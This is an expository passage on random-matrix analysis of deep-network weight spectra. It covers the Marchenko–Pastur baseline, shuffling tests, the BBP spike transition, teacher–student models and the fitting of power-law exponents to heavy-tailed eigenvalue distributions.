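# Heavy-tailed weight spectra, rank measures and training phases in deep neural networks

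## Weight matrices, their spectra and the random baseline

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object shown. Most of what the network has learned is stored in its weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. One way to study a weight matrix is to compare its spectrum, a list of numbers describing how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, with the spectrum of a random matrix. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) did this for many well-known image and language networks and sorted the results into "5+1 phases of training". The phases range from spectra that look random to spectra with a heavy tail, in which very large values are far more common than they would be by chance. The extra phase is a collapse in which much of the spectrum falls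 to zero.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the phases, whether the tails follow a power law, and how much they can infer about a network's quality from a spectrum. To follow these disagreements, the reader needs to know what the spectrum of a random matrix looks like.

### Layers, weights and training

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used a small network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The first layer turns that list into 512 numbers, the next two layers each turn 512 numbers into another 512, and the last layer produces one score for each class.

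Every layer works in the same way. It multiplies the incoming list a by its weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function f to each result:

a_new = f(W a_old + b)

Multiplying by W makes each outgoing number a weighted sum of all the incoming ones, with the weights taken from one row of W. In the middle layers of this network, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Without f, the whole stack would be no more powerful than a single layer, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

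Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the training images at every step would be slow, so the program estimates it from a mini-batch, a small sample of images (32 in Thamm and colleagues' case), and draws a new sample for each step. After many thousands of steps, the weight matrix is its random starting matrix plus the sum of these small changes.

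### Singular values, and the one case with an exact solution

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. The singular value decomposition breaks a matrix down into these directions and stretch factors.

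An eigenvalue of a square matrix is a factor by which the matrix scales some vector without turning it. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, are the squares of the singular values of W, here 9 and 1.

In one kind of network the singular values tell the whole story of learning. Drop the function f from every layer and the result is a deep linear network, useless in practice but open to exact analysis. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved it. The training data link certain input patterns to certain output patterns, and each such link, or mode, has a strength s, which is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The network has its own current strength u for the same mode. With two weight matrices in a row, u grows according to

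du/dt = (2/τ) · u · (s − u)

where the constant τ sets the speed of learning. Growth is slow while u is tiny, then fast, and it stops when u reaches s. The time to get halfway from a small starting value u₀ is (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀), so stronger modes come first. Suppose u₀ = 0.01. A mode with s = 4 is half learned after 0.75τ, while a mode with s = 1 needs 2.3τ. When the strong mode has reached 95 per cent of its final strength, the weak one has reached about 9 per cent.

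The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, steps small enough to treat time as continuous, and starting weights already aligned with the modes, so that each mode evolves independently. It also fails once the network is truly non-linear, because the input then determines which numbers f sets to zero, and there is no single product matrix whose modes can be followed. The review *Neural networks* (2023) calls an exact account of learning for any depth and any data a "gold standard" that has been reached for linear networks but not yet for general ones. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, have since extended exact methods to non-linear networks, but only in the limit of extremely wide layers, and their theory does not cover the language models they trained.

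Researchers study ordinary networks empirically, by saving the weight matrices, computing their spectra and looking for regularities. The linear case gives some reason to expect that learning will change the singular values in a detectable way, but this has not been proved for non-linear networks.

### From a weight matrix to a histogram

Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M. (A matrix that is wider than it is tall can simply be turned on its side, which leaves its non-zero singular values alone.) First multiply out WᵀW and divide by N. The result is an M by M table whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of columns j and k of W, in other words a measure of how much those two columns overlap. Next compute its M eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_M, each of which equals a squared singular value of W divided by N. Then draw their histogram, scaled to a total area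 of one. This is the empirical spectral distribution, or ESD. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, write it as

ρ(λ) = (1/M) · Σ δ(λ − λᵢ)

which is just a formal way of putting a spike of weight 1/M at each eigenvalue.

For the 2 by 2 matrix above, the eigenvalues are 9/2 and 1/2. Their average is 2.5, which is also the average of the squared entries (4, 1, 1 and 4). These two averages are equal for every matrix. So if the average squared entry stays fixed during learning, some eigenvalues can grow only if others shrink.

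The ESD describes how much W stretches its inputs but not in which directions, so two matrices with identical spectra can compute quite different functions.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If a matrix of 1000 rows and 250 columns is filled with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance one, the 250 eigenvalues spread from about 0.25 to about 2.25. They would all be close to 1 if the columns did not overlap, because each column has an average squared entry of about 1. Two random columns overlap only slightly, with an average product typically around 0.03, positive or negative. But there are 31,125 pairs of columns, and their combined overlaps produce the spread. An eigenvalue of 2.2 can therefore arise by chance, and could easily be mistaken for a sign of structure.

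Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the exact shape in 1967. Let the entries be independent with mean zero and the same finite variance σ², and let the matrix grow while its aspect ratio Q = N/M stays fixed. The ESD then settles down to the density

ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ⁺ − λ)(λ − λ⁻)) / λ

between the two edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

and to zero everywhere else. In the example Q is 4, so 1/√Q is 0.5 and the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. The density leans to the left, with its peak at λ = 0.45. Of the 250 eigenvalues, one should expect about 21 between 0.45 and 0.55 but only about 5 between 1.95 and 2.05.

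The formula depends only on Q and σ². For σ² = 1, the range is widest for a square matrix (Q = 1), from 0 to 4, and narrows to between 0.47 and 1.73 at Q = 10, because longer random columns tend to be closer to orthogonal. The distribution of the entries hardly matters unless its tails are very heavy. Thamm and colleagues drew their starting weights from a uniform distribution and remark that Gaussian weights give the same distribution of singular values.

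Unit variance is chosen for convenience. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) points out that the starting variance in real networks is usually of order 1/N, and the eigenvalues shrink with it. Glorot initialisation, a common recipe, uses a variance of 2/(N + M), which is 0.0016 for a 1000 by 250 layer. The edges then lie at 0.0004 and 0.0036, but the shape is the same, and dividing by the variance brings back 0.25 and 2.25.

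The law is strictly about infinitely large matrices, so the edge of a real one is a little blurred. The blur is small. Martin and Mahoney give its scale as

Δλ = (1/√Q) · (λ⁺)^(2/3) · M^(−2/3)

which comes to about 0.022 for the example. Over many random draws the largest eigenvalue follows a known distribution, the Tracy–Widom law, and on this scale it lands mostly between 2.17 and 2.28. An eigenvalue of 2.26 is therefore unremarkable, whereas one of 2.6 lies some sixteen units of Δλ beyond the edge and calls for an explanation. This sharpness is what makes the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law so useful as a baseline. The histogram as a whole is a fairly blunt instrument, but its upper edge is not.

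A trained layer is harder to compare with the MP law than a random one, because training can change the variance and the analyst has to choose σ². Thamm and colleagues, for instance, fit a modified version of the law with an extra free parameter that in effect estimates how much of the spectrum still follows it. Saying that the bulk fits the MP law is a weaker claim than saying that the matrix matches the law for its measured variance, and the two are easy to confuse.

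### The shuffling test

Randomly shuffling the entries of a trained matrix W and recomputing its spectrum gives a baseline. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the entries, so their variance and the average eigenvalue stay the same.

For example, if the last 125 columns of the random 1000 by 250 matrix are overwritten with copies of the first 125, a histogram of the entries looks almost the same. But 125 eigenvalues drop to zero, and the other 125 spread between about 0.84 and 3.66. Shuffling the entries returns all 250 eigenvalues to the range from 0.25 to 2.25. Since shuffling changes only the arrangement of the entries, the difference between the two spectra must come from that arrangement.

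Each shuffle is a single random draw, so it helps to shuffle more than once. Prakash and Martin shuffle each layer 50 times at every saved stage of training, and Martin and Mahoney suggest at least 100 shuffles to estimate σ².

Even after shuffling, the spectrum may not follow the MP law. If a single entry of the example matrix is changed to 60, its column will have an average squared entry of about 4.6 wherever the shuffle moves it, and the largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than that. The effect of a non-zero average entry also remains, because shuffling doesn't change a constant shift. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) concludes that a large eigenvalue that remains after shuffling must reflect the sizes of the entries, not their correlations. Prakash and Martin found nine such eigenvalues beyond the random edge in one layer of a small digit-recognition network after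 very long training. Comparing the original spectrum with the shuffled one therefore tests the arrangement of the weights, while comparing the shuffled spectrum with the MP law tests their sizes.

### What a good fit leaves open

A trained layer may have learned something even if its ESD follows the MP law and shuffling makes no difference. Martin and Mahoney write that a good fit means only that any learned part is too weak to show in the spectrum.

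A matrix can contain a detectable pattern even when its spectrum looks like pure noise. If we assign a plus or minus sign to each row and column of the example matrix, then add 0.03 to every entry whose row and column signs agree and subtract 0.03 from every other entry, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge. By Martin and Mahoney's formula, an eigenvalue would separate from the rest only if the pattern's size reached about 0.045 per entry. But anyone who knows the signs can detect the pattern by flipping the sign of each entry whose row and column signs differ, then adding up all the entries. The pattern contributes 7,500 to the total, which is fifteen times the standard deviation of about 500 from the random entries. The other layers of the network train alongside this one and can come to depend on such a pattern.

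In the theory of Lauditi and colleagues, an eigenvalue leaves the random range only when the accumulated changes to the weights pass a threshold, so a layer can learn for a while before the learning is visible in its spectrum.

Thamm and colleagues trained a version of their network in a "lazy" regime, in which a change to the output scale keeps the weights very close to their starting values. The spectrum of its second hidden layer remained almost exactly MP, yet the network classified 50.4 per cent of unseen images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 55.2 per cent for their normally trained network. Restoring this layer's starting weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3 per cent. Most of the network's accuracy therefore did not depend on what the layer had learned, but about eight points did, and that learning was not visible in the spectrum. When they subtracted the starting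 matrix and analysed the change by itself, they found that it had a learned part of low rank, that is, one confined to a few directions. This method requires a saved copy of the starting weights.

Even subtracting the random baseline doesn't help in the last example they mention. A teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student network of the same design learns to imitate it perfectly. The student's weights then contain all the information about the task, but they look random because the teacher is random, so no comparison can distinguish them from a random matrix.

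## How learned structure pushes eigenvalues out of the random bulk

Martin and Mahoney model a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal,

W ≈ W_rand + Δ

where W_rand is noise that follows the MP law and Δ is the signal. The noise is not quite the same thing as the starting weights. Part of what training adds looks random too, because it depends on which images happened to land in which mini-batch, and the model counts that part as noise. So W_rand stands for whatever still looks random at the end of training, and nobody needs a saved copy of the starting weights to use the model.

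Whether Δ shows up in the ESD depends on its size and its rank, the number of independent directions in which it acts. A signal may be easy to see when it is concentrated in one direction but too weak to notice when it is spread evenly over a hundred perpendicular directions, because it then has only a tenth of its strength in each. Gradient descent begins by building a low-rank signal, which helps that signal show up in the ESD.

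### Why the signal has low rank at first

A dense layer has a weight connecting every input to every output. Let φ be the vector of inputs to the layer for one training example, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢφⱼ. These products form a matrix, the outer product gφᵀ. For example, if g = (2, −1) and φ = (1, 3), its rows are (2, 6) and (−1, −3). Every row is a multiple of φ, so the matrix has rank one.

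A mini-batch of B examples contributes a sum of B such outer products, which has rank at most B, so after T steps the accumulated change has rank at most BT. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so each example contributes one outer product per position.) This bound soon stops limiting the rank. With batches of 32, the change to a 1000 by 250 matrix could have full rank after eight steps.

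What keeps the rank low for longer is that the examples in a batch mostly push in similar directions. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, study a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Leaving aside any penalty on the size of the weights, the gradient for its first layer is

G = γ Xᵀ[(r aᵀ) ∘ f′(XWᵀ)]

Here X holds one training example per row, r lists the network's errors on those examples, a holds the output-layer weights, γ is a scaling constant, f′ is the slope of the function f, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix r aᵀ has rank one. If f had the same slope everywhere, G would be a multiple of (Xᵀr)aᵀ and would also have rank one, regardless of the number of examples.

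Real slopes vary from neuron to neuron and from example to example. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this variation adds at most one more large direction. If the inputs have no very dominant direction, the gradient is close to rank one. A moderately dominant direction makes it close to rank two, and a very dominant one can bring it back to rank one, now aligned with that direction. In their simulations with 750 examples, 1,000 inputs and 1,250 hidden neurons, only one or two singular values of the gradient were clearly larger than the rest, although the simple count allows up to 750.

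The theorems assume Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer. Those for weak and moderate directions also require a smooth f, which excludes ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorems also describe one gradient at a time, but the large directions can turn during training, so Δ can pick up new ones. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, adds a full-rank term to the gradient, but that term is proportional to W, so it only rescales the existing weights.

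### The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition

The simplest signal is a single outer product, Δ = |Δ| u vᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and |Δ| is the strength. The earlier pattern of ±0.03 entries in the 1000 by 250 matrix is one such signal, with strength 0.03 · √250,000 = 15.

Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché showed in 2005, for a closely related class of matrices, that a growing signal emerges from the bulk at a sharp threshold. This is now called the BBP transition. In the form that Martin and Mahoney use, and for noise of variance one, the signal is invisible in the ESD until

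|Δ| > (NM)^(1/4)

and beyond that point the largest eigenvalue sits at

λ_max = (1/Q + |Δ|²/N) · (1 + N/|Δ|²)

For the 1000 by 250 matrix, the threshold is the fourth root of 250,000, or about 22.4. A signal of strength 20 is below it, so the largest eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge of 2.25. At strength 30 the formula gives (0.25 + 0.9) · (1 + 1.111) = 2.43, just above the edge. At strength 40 it gives (0.25 + 1.6) · (1 + 0.625) = 3.01, well above the edge.

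Why should there be a threshold at all? Consider how much W stretches the signal direction v. The noise alone stretches v to a squared length of about N, and the signal adds |Δ|², since the two contributions are nearly perpendicular. Divided by N, that makes 1 + |Δ|²/N, or 1.4 for a signal of strength 20. But the noise has directions of its own that reach 2.25, so v doesn't stand out. Even at strength 30 the signal direction reaches only 1.9. The largest eigenvalue can still leave the bulk because its eigenvector need not point exactly along v: it can lean towards noise directions that happen to help. Writing x for |Δ|²/N and multiplying out the formula separates the two effects:

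λ_max = (1 + x) + (1/Q)(1 + 1/x)

The first bracket is the stretch along v, and the rest is the gain from leaning. This gain is 0.53 at strength 30 and 0.41 at strength 40.

This form also shows that the formula meets the bulk edge. The sum x + 1/(Qx) is smallest at the threshold, x = 1/√Q, where λ_max = 1 + 1/Q + 2/√Q = (1 + 1/√Q)² = λ⁺. In the example, the threshold is x = 0.5, and the formula gives 0.75 · 3 = 2.25. Below the threshold the formula is invalid but still returns plausible numbers. It gives 2.275 for strengths of both 20 and 25, but that eigenvalue exists only at strength 25.

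That second eigenvalue would be hard to recognise anyway. It lies about 0.022 above the bulk edge at 2.25, which is roughly the scale of the edge's random fluctuations, and a spike's position varies between runs by order 1/√N, here about 0.03. The transition is therefore slightly gradual in a single finite matrix.

The eigenvector changes at the same point. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, give a formula for the squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the signal direction, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Applied to the example matrix, it gives the last column here:

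| Signal strength | Change per entry (sign pattern) | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.040 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 22.4 | 0.045 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 30 | 0.060 | 2.43 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.080 | 3.01 | 0.78 |

The zeros hold strictly only for infinitely large matrices. At strength 30 the spike is clearly real, but nearly half of its eigenvector is noise, so the learned direction read from a weak spike is rather corrupted. A visible signal can also be very small. At strength 40 it accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the sum of the squared entries.

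### A solvable model of the transition during training

So far the signal has been added by hand. Park and colleagues ask whether gradient descent produces the same transition on its own, and they answer exactly for a very simple network. A teacher matrix W* = u vᵀ, of rank one and strength one, labels the data. The student, a linear network with a single weight matrix of the same shape, learns to copy it. The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussians with variance one, and training uses infinite data and the full gradient at every step.

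Under these assumptions each step of size ε moves the student a fraction ε of the remaining way to the teacher. After t steps

W_t = (1 − ε)ᵗ W₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] W*

which is exactly a noise term plus a signal term. Training shrinks the first and grows the second. If the starting weights have variance σ_W² divided by the longer side of the matrix, the spike appears at

t_c = −ln(1 + σ_W Q^(−1/4)) / ln(1 − ε)

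for any ε between 0 and 1. Take Q = 2, as in their simulations of 100 by 200 matrices, with σ_W = 1. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives 5.8, so the spike emerges at the sixth step, and for ε = 0.01 it emerges at the sixty-first. In both cases the student has by then picked up about 46 per cent of the teacher. Larger steps bring the spike out sooner, and any step between 0.46 and 1 does it at once.

After five steps of size 0.1, the loss has fallen by 65 per cent, but the spectrum still has no spike. Most of that fall comes from the student shrinking its own random weights, not from learning the teacher, because the squared entries of the starting matrix add up to about 100 and those of the teacher to 1. The shrinking noise also makes the spike appear earlier. If the bulk had kept its original width while the signal grew at the same rate, the spike would not have appeared until the eighteenth step.

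This is probably the model's least realistic feature. The model has unlimited data in every input direction, so the gradient constrains every weight and removes all of the initial noise. In the wide CIFAR-10 networks that Lauditi and colleagues trained, by contrast, the bulk hardly moved while spikes left it.

Park and colleagues also calculate the first training step after adding a non-linear function to both teacher and student. The update has the same form as in the linear case, but both terms are rescaled. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the pull towards the teacher is a quarter of its linear value and the shrinking of the old weights is half. A threshold therefore still exists, but at a different step size. They have no exact solution for later steps, but in simulations of 75 steps, the boundaries calculated for the first step still separated the settings that produced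 alignment with the teacher from those that did not. In networks with more layers, the calculation works only for the first layer.

They then trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Real data come without a teacher matrix, so they compared the first layer's top singular vectors across runs that started from different random weights. Learned directions should agree across runs, unlike noise directions. At the step sizes and starting variances that gave low error on unseen faces, a set of leading directions agreed. With small steps and large starting weights, the agreement was no better than chance.

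With overly large steps, however, the runs again shared a leading direction, but this time it largely matched the principal components of the photographs, the directions in which the pictures vary most, regardless of anyone's age. Repeating a run can therefore show that a direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, but the direction may still reflect the inputs and have little to do with the task.

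A spike can also disappear during training. In a related solvable model, *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that a spike may never emerge, may emerge and stay, or may emerge and later sink back into the bulk. The last can happen when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The student network learns the teacher early from the high-variance directions, then keeps fitting noise along the low-variance ones until the widening bulk covers the spike. In that case, the student matches the teacher best at some point while the spike is visible, and the spectrum at the end of training shows no sign of the spike.

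### LeNet5

The standard example of a bulk with spikes in a real network is LeNet5, a convolutional network from the late 1990s that was used commercially to read handwritten digits. Martin and Mahoney rebuilt it and trained it on MNIST, a standard set of such digits, until it correctly classified all the training images and 99.25 per cent of unseen ones. They then examined its first dense layer, a 2450 by 500 matrix with Q = 4.9.

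Most of the 500 eigenvalues fit an MP curve that ends near 3.5. A small part of the distribution extends past this edge, between 3.5 and 5, and clear spikes appear above 5, the largest at about 25.

The BBP formula converts these positions into signal strengths. For Q = 4.9 and variance one the edge would be at 2.11, so an edge at 3.5 implies a noise variance of about 1.66. Relative to that noise, an eigenvalue of 25 requires a signal about five and a half times the threshold, and a spike at 5 requires one roughly twice the threshold. The squared overlaps are about 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If the model holds, the eigenvectors of LeNet5's outer spikes therefore align closely with the learned directions. Martin and Mahoney compare the natural dividing line in this kind of spectrum to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that suppresses directions below a chosen size and largely spares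 those above it.

Choosing the bulk edge is partly a matter of judgement. In MiniAlexNet, a small image network that Martin and Mahoney trained repeatedly, one choice of edge for the first dense layer gave 9 spikes. Another choice fitted the shape of the bulk better and left 18 eigenvalues outside it, half of them only just outside. Shuffling the weights gives a reasonable first estimate of the noise variance, but it is slightly too high because shuffling keeps the spikes' contribution to the squared weights. This error hardly matters for a layer with clear spikes, but it matters a good deal for eigenvalues near the edge, which are already hard to classify.

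### How the eigenvectors of spikes differ

An eigenvector of WᵀW has one component for each column of W. When W is random, these components behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the eigenvector is spread across all the columns. An eigenvector is localised if a few components account for most of its magnitude.

Martin and Mahoney's measures of how localised a vector is include the participation ratio, ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₄, which is the vector's length divided by the fourth root of the sum of its components' fourth powers. For a vector with 250 components, the ratio is 1 if only one component is nonzero, 1.8 if ten are equal in magnitude and the rest are zero, and 4.0 if all 250 are equal in magnitude. A typical noise eigenvector has a ratio of about 3.0. A second measure divides the sum of the components' absolute values by the largest absolute value, and a third is the entropy of the components'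 histogram. For all three, a lower value means a more localised vector.

They measured how localised the eigenvectors were in the first dense layer of MiniAlexNet, which has 4,096 inputs and 384 neurons, over ten training runs. The eigenvectors of spikes tended to be more localised than those of the bulk, but the difference was smaller in the next layer, where the spikes lay closer to the bulk. They interpret this as a sign that a strong signal concentrates information in a few components.

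This localisation is an observation about trained networks that the signal-plus-noise model does not predict. A signal of any strength can involve every column equally. The plus-and-minus pattern is one example, and at strength 40 its spike eigenvector would have a participation ratio of about 3.4, making it less localised than the noise. So localisation suggests that the learned directions in this layer rely on relatively few neurons, but its absence would not show that a spike is spurious. The overlap between runs that Park and colleagues measure seems the better test of whether a direction is reproducible, though it requires training the network several times.

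### Where the model breaks down

The BBP formula assumes that the signal is independent of the noise. This holds in the linear teacher–student model because the teacher is fixed in advance and every training step moves the weights directly toward it. In an ordinary network, the lists g and φ come from running the examples through the network, including its initial weights, so the directions that training adds depend on the random matrix they are added to.

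Dependence between the signal and the noise can have a large effect on the spectrum. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the signal lies exactly along the top singular directions of the noise in the 1000 by 250 matrix. Its strength then adds directly to the largest singular value of the noise, which is √2250, or 47.4. A signal of strength 5 raises the largest eigenvalue to 52.4²/1000 = 2.75, whereas an independent signal would need to be more than four times as strong just to reach the threshold. Lauditi and colleagues derive a corrected condition for very wide networks that accounts for this dependence. For an ordinary layer, strengths inferred from the spikes, including those above for LeNet5, are best treated as rough estimates.

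The other assumption, that the signal has only a few directions, works fairly well for networks that sort images into ten classes. It fails for the ImageNet classifier and the small language models that Lauditi and colleagues trained, where learning reshapes the bulk itself. They suspect this is because of the number of outputs, since a language model chooses among some 50,000 possible tokens and each can contribute its own direction. Even when a bulk keeps its shape, separate tests are needed to establish that it is random.

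A moderate number of signal directions, far fewer than would fill the matrix, is enough to blur the boundary between noise and signal. If the 1000 by 250 matrix has five perpendicular signals of strengths 24, 28, 32, 36 and 40, the spikes land at 2.26, 2.35, 2.52, 2.74 and 3.01, and there is no longer a clear gap above the bulk edge at 2.25. With dozens of signals of graded strength, the histogram would slope smoothly into a long tail, with no clear point where noise ends and signal begins.

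## Heavy-tailed spectra and whether they follow a power law

In most of the large networks that Martin and Mahoney examined, the eigenvalues thin out gradually in a long tail, with no visible bulk edge. They model this tail as a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α), and use the exponent α to summarise the layer. Thamm and colleagues tested some of the same layers and obtained the same exponents, but concluded that most of the tails are not power laws. Both results can be right, because an exponent can be fitted to a tail that does not follow a power law.

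### Power laws and their look-alikes

A tail is heavy if it thins out more slowly than an exponential. In a power law with α = 3, doubling λ divides the density by eight anywhere in the tail. In an exponential density e^(−λ), doubling λ from 5 to 10 divides the density by about 150, and doubling it from 10 to 20 divides it by about 22,000. An exponential therefore has a natural scale, beyond which values are practically absent, while a power law has none. This lack of scale appeals to Martin and Mahoney, who interpret a power-law tail as a sign of learned correlations of every size, with no dividing line between signal and noise.

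On logarithmic axes, a power-law density is a straight line of slope −α, and the number of eigenvalues above λ, plotted against λ, is a straight line of slope −(α − 1). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If the tail had no upper limit, the mean eigenvalue would be infinite for α ≤ 2 and the variance would be infinite for α ≤ 3.

Other distributions can look nearly straight over a short range. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve. A truncated power law multiplies λ^(−α) by an exponential cut-off e^(−λ/c), so it behaves like a power law well below c and dies away above it. The table gives the local steepness of each curve on logarithmic axes, for parameters chosen to make them similar near λ = 10:

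| Distribution | Steepness at λ = 10 | At λ = 20 | At λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Log-normal (median 1, standard deviation of ln λ 1.5) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Truncated power law, α = 2, c = 50 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Exponential, e^(−λ/10) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

It would take many eigenvalues between 10 and 20 to tell the first three apart. By 100 they are clearly different, but a real layer may have only a handful of eigenvalues that large.

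A long tail alone does not rule out a bulk with many spikes, because a few dozen signals of graded strength also look like a smooth slope.

### Random matrices with heavy-tailed entries

The Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law assumes entries of finite variance. To get a baseline for heavy-tailed spectra, Martin and Mahoney use random matrices whose independent entries have a power-law tail, with density proportional to 1/|x|^(1+μ). The chance that an entry exceeds t in size falls as t^(−μ), so very large entries are more common when the tail index μ is smaller.

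A short argument connects μ to α. If one entry x is far larger than everything else in its column, it produces an eigenvalue of about x²/N. That eigenvalue exceeds λ when |x| exceeds √(Nλ), which happens with a probability proportional to λ^(−μ/2). The density is the rate at which this probability falls, so it is proportional to λ^(−(1+μ/2)), and

α = 1 + μ/2

Martin and Mahoney distinguish three ranges of μ. When μ is below 2, the entries have infinite variance, the MP law does not apply, and the spectrum follows a power law with no bulk edge. Between 2 and 4, they also give a power law with no edge. Above 4, the spectrum of a large matrix follows the MP law, although the edge can look ragged in a matrix of ordinary size.

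In this middle range, the entries have finite variance, so the MP law still describes the histogram of an infinitely large matrix. The spectrum still has a power-law tail, which contains more eigenvalues as the matrix grows, but a smaller share of them. Suppose the 1000 by 250 matrix has entries of random sign whose sizes are at least 1 and have μ = 3. Their variance is 3, and by the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché formula a single entry must exceed about 39 in size to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk. On average, about four of the 250,000 entries are that large. In a matrix ten times larger in each direction, about 14 entries produce outliers, but there are 2,500 eigenvalues, so the share of outliers falls from 1.7 to 0.5 per cent.

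With μ = 5, only about one in eighty matrices of size 1000 by 250 would contain an entry large enough to matter. With μ = 1, the largest entry is typically around 250,000, which alone produces an eigenvalue of about 60 million.

### Why the fitted exponent exceeds the limiting one

The formula α = 1 + μ/2 gives an α between 2 and 3 for μ between 2 and 4. But in *SETOL*, a theoretical sequel to the 2018 work, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) give a range of 2 to 6 for the same values of μ. The wider range comes from simulations in which they generated random matrices with known μ and fitted α to the spectra. The fitted α rose faster with μ than it does in the formula, by an amount that depends on the aspect ratio Q.

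The μ = 3 example suggests why. Its four outliers are too few to determine an exponent, so a fit has to include the upper part of the bulk, which falls off steeply towards its edge. As μ approaches 4, the true tail loses its eigenvalues and the bulk dominates the fit.

| Tail index μ | Variance of the entries | α in the limit | α fitted to finite matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Infinite | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
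| 2 to 4 | Finite | 2 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Above 4 | Finite | MP bulk only | Above 6, and uninformative |

The last column is calibrated for matrices of roughly the size Martin and Mahoney simulated, so converting a fitted α into a μ is risky. The last layer of the image network AlexNet has α = 3.02. The limiting formula gives a μ of about 4, but they show that a random matrix of the same shape with μ = 2.5 has a very similar spectrum. For another AlexNet layer, with α = 2.29, they also suggest a μ of at most about 2.5.

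These random matrices differ from trained ones in a more basic way. Martin and Hinrichs report that a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, almost always fits the weights of trained layers well, and that the weights are not heavy-tailed. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix with independent Laplace entries of variance one, the largest entry would be around 12, but it would have to exceed 64 to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk by itself.

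The heavy tails of such layers must therefore come from how the weights are arranged rather than from individual large weights, so shuffling the weights should remove them. The matrix with heavy-tailed entries has a similar spectrum for a different reason, and Martin and Mahoney say explicitly that they use it as a model of strong correlations. This does not explain why training produces those correlations.

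### Fitting the exponent

Martin and Mahoney fit α with a procedure that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009. A power law can describe only the tail, so the procedure must find where the tail begins. It tries each eigenvalue as the lower cut-off λ_min and keeps the n eigenvalues above it.

For each cut-off it finds the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate:

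α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Suppose the cut-off is 2 and the eigenvalues above it are 2.2, 2.6, 3.2, 4.4 and 8. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the cut-off sum to 3.00, so the estimate is α = 1 + 5/3.00 = 2.67. If the largest eigenvalue were 16 instead of 8, the estimate would be 2.35. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, here 0.75, so five eigenvalues are too few to estimate α precisely. With a hundred eigenvalues and α near 3, the standard error would be about 0.2.

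To choose among the cut-offs, the procedure computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D for each one and keeps the cut-off with the smallest D. This distance is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. In the five-eigenvalue example, the fitted power law puts 35 per cent of the tail below 2.6, but only one of the five eigenvalues (20 per cent) is below that value. This is the largest gap, so D is 0.15.

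Two different cut-offs can give almost equally small values of D. Martin and Hinrichs show this for the last layer of VGG19, a 2014 image network, where the plot of D against the cut-off has two minima of nearly the same depth. They describe one of the resulting fits as good and the other as bad, and say such cases are not uncommon.

The last step is to compare the power law with other distributions, usually using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one fitted distribution than under another. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with a truncated power law, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a log-normal.

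They also tested the fitting procedure on random matrices with known μ. It worked well for μ below 2, deviated substantially between 2 and 4, and was unreliable above 4. They therefore trusted it only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5.

### The survey of pre-trained networks

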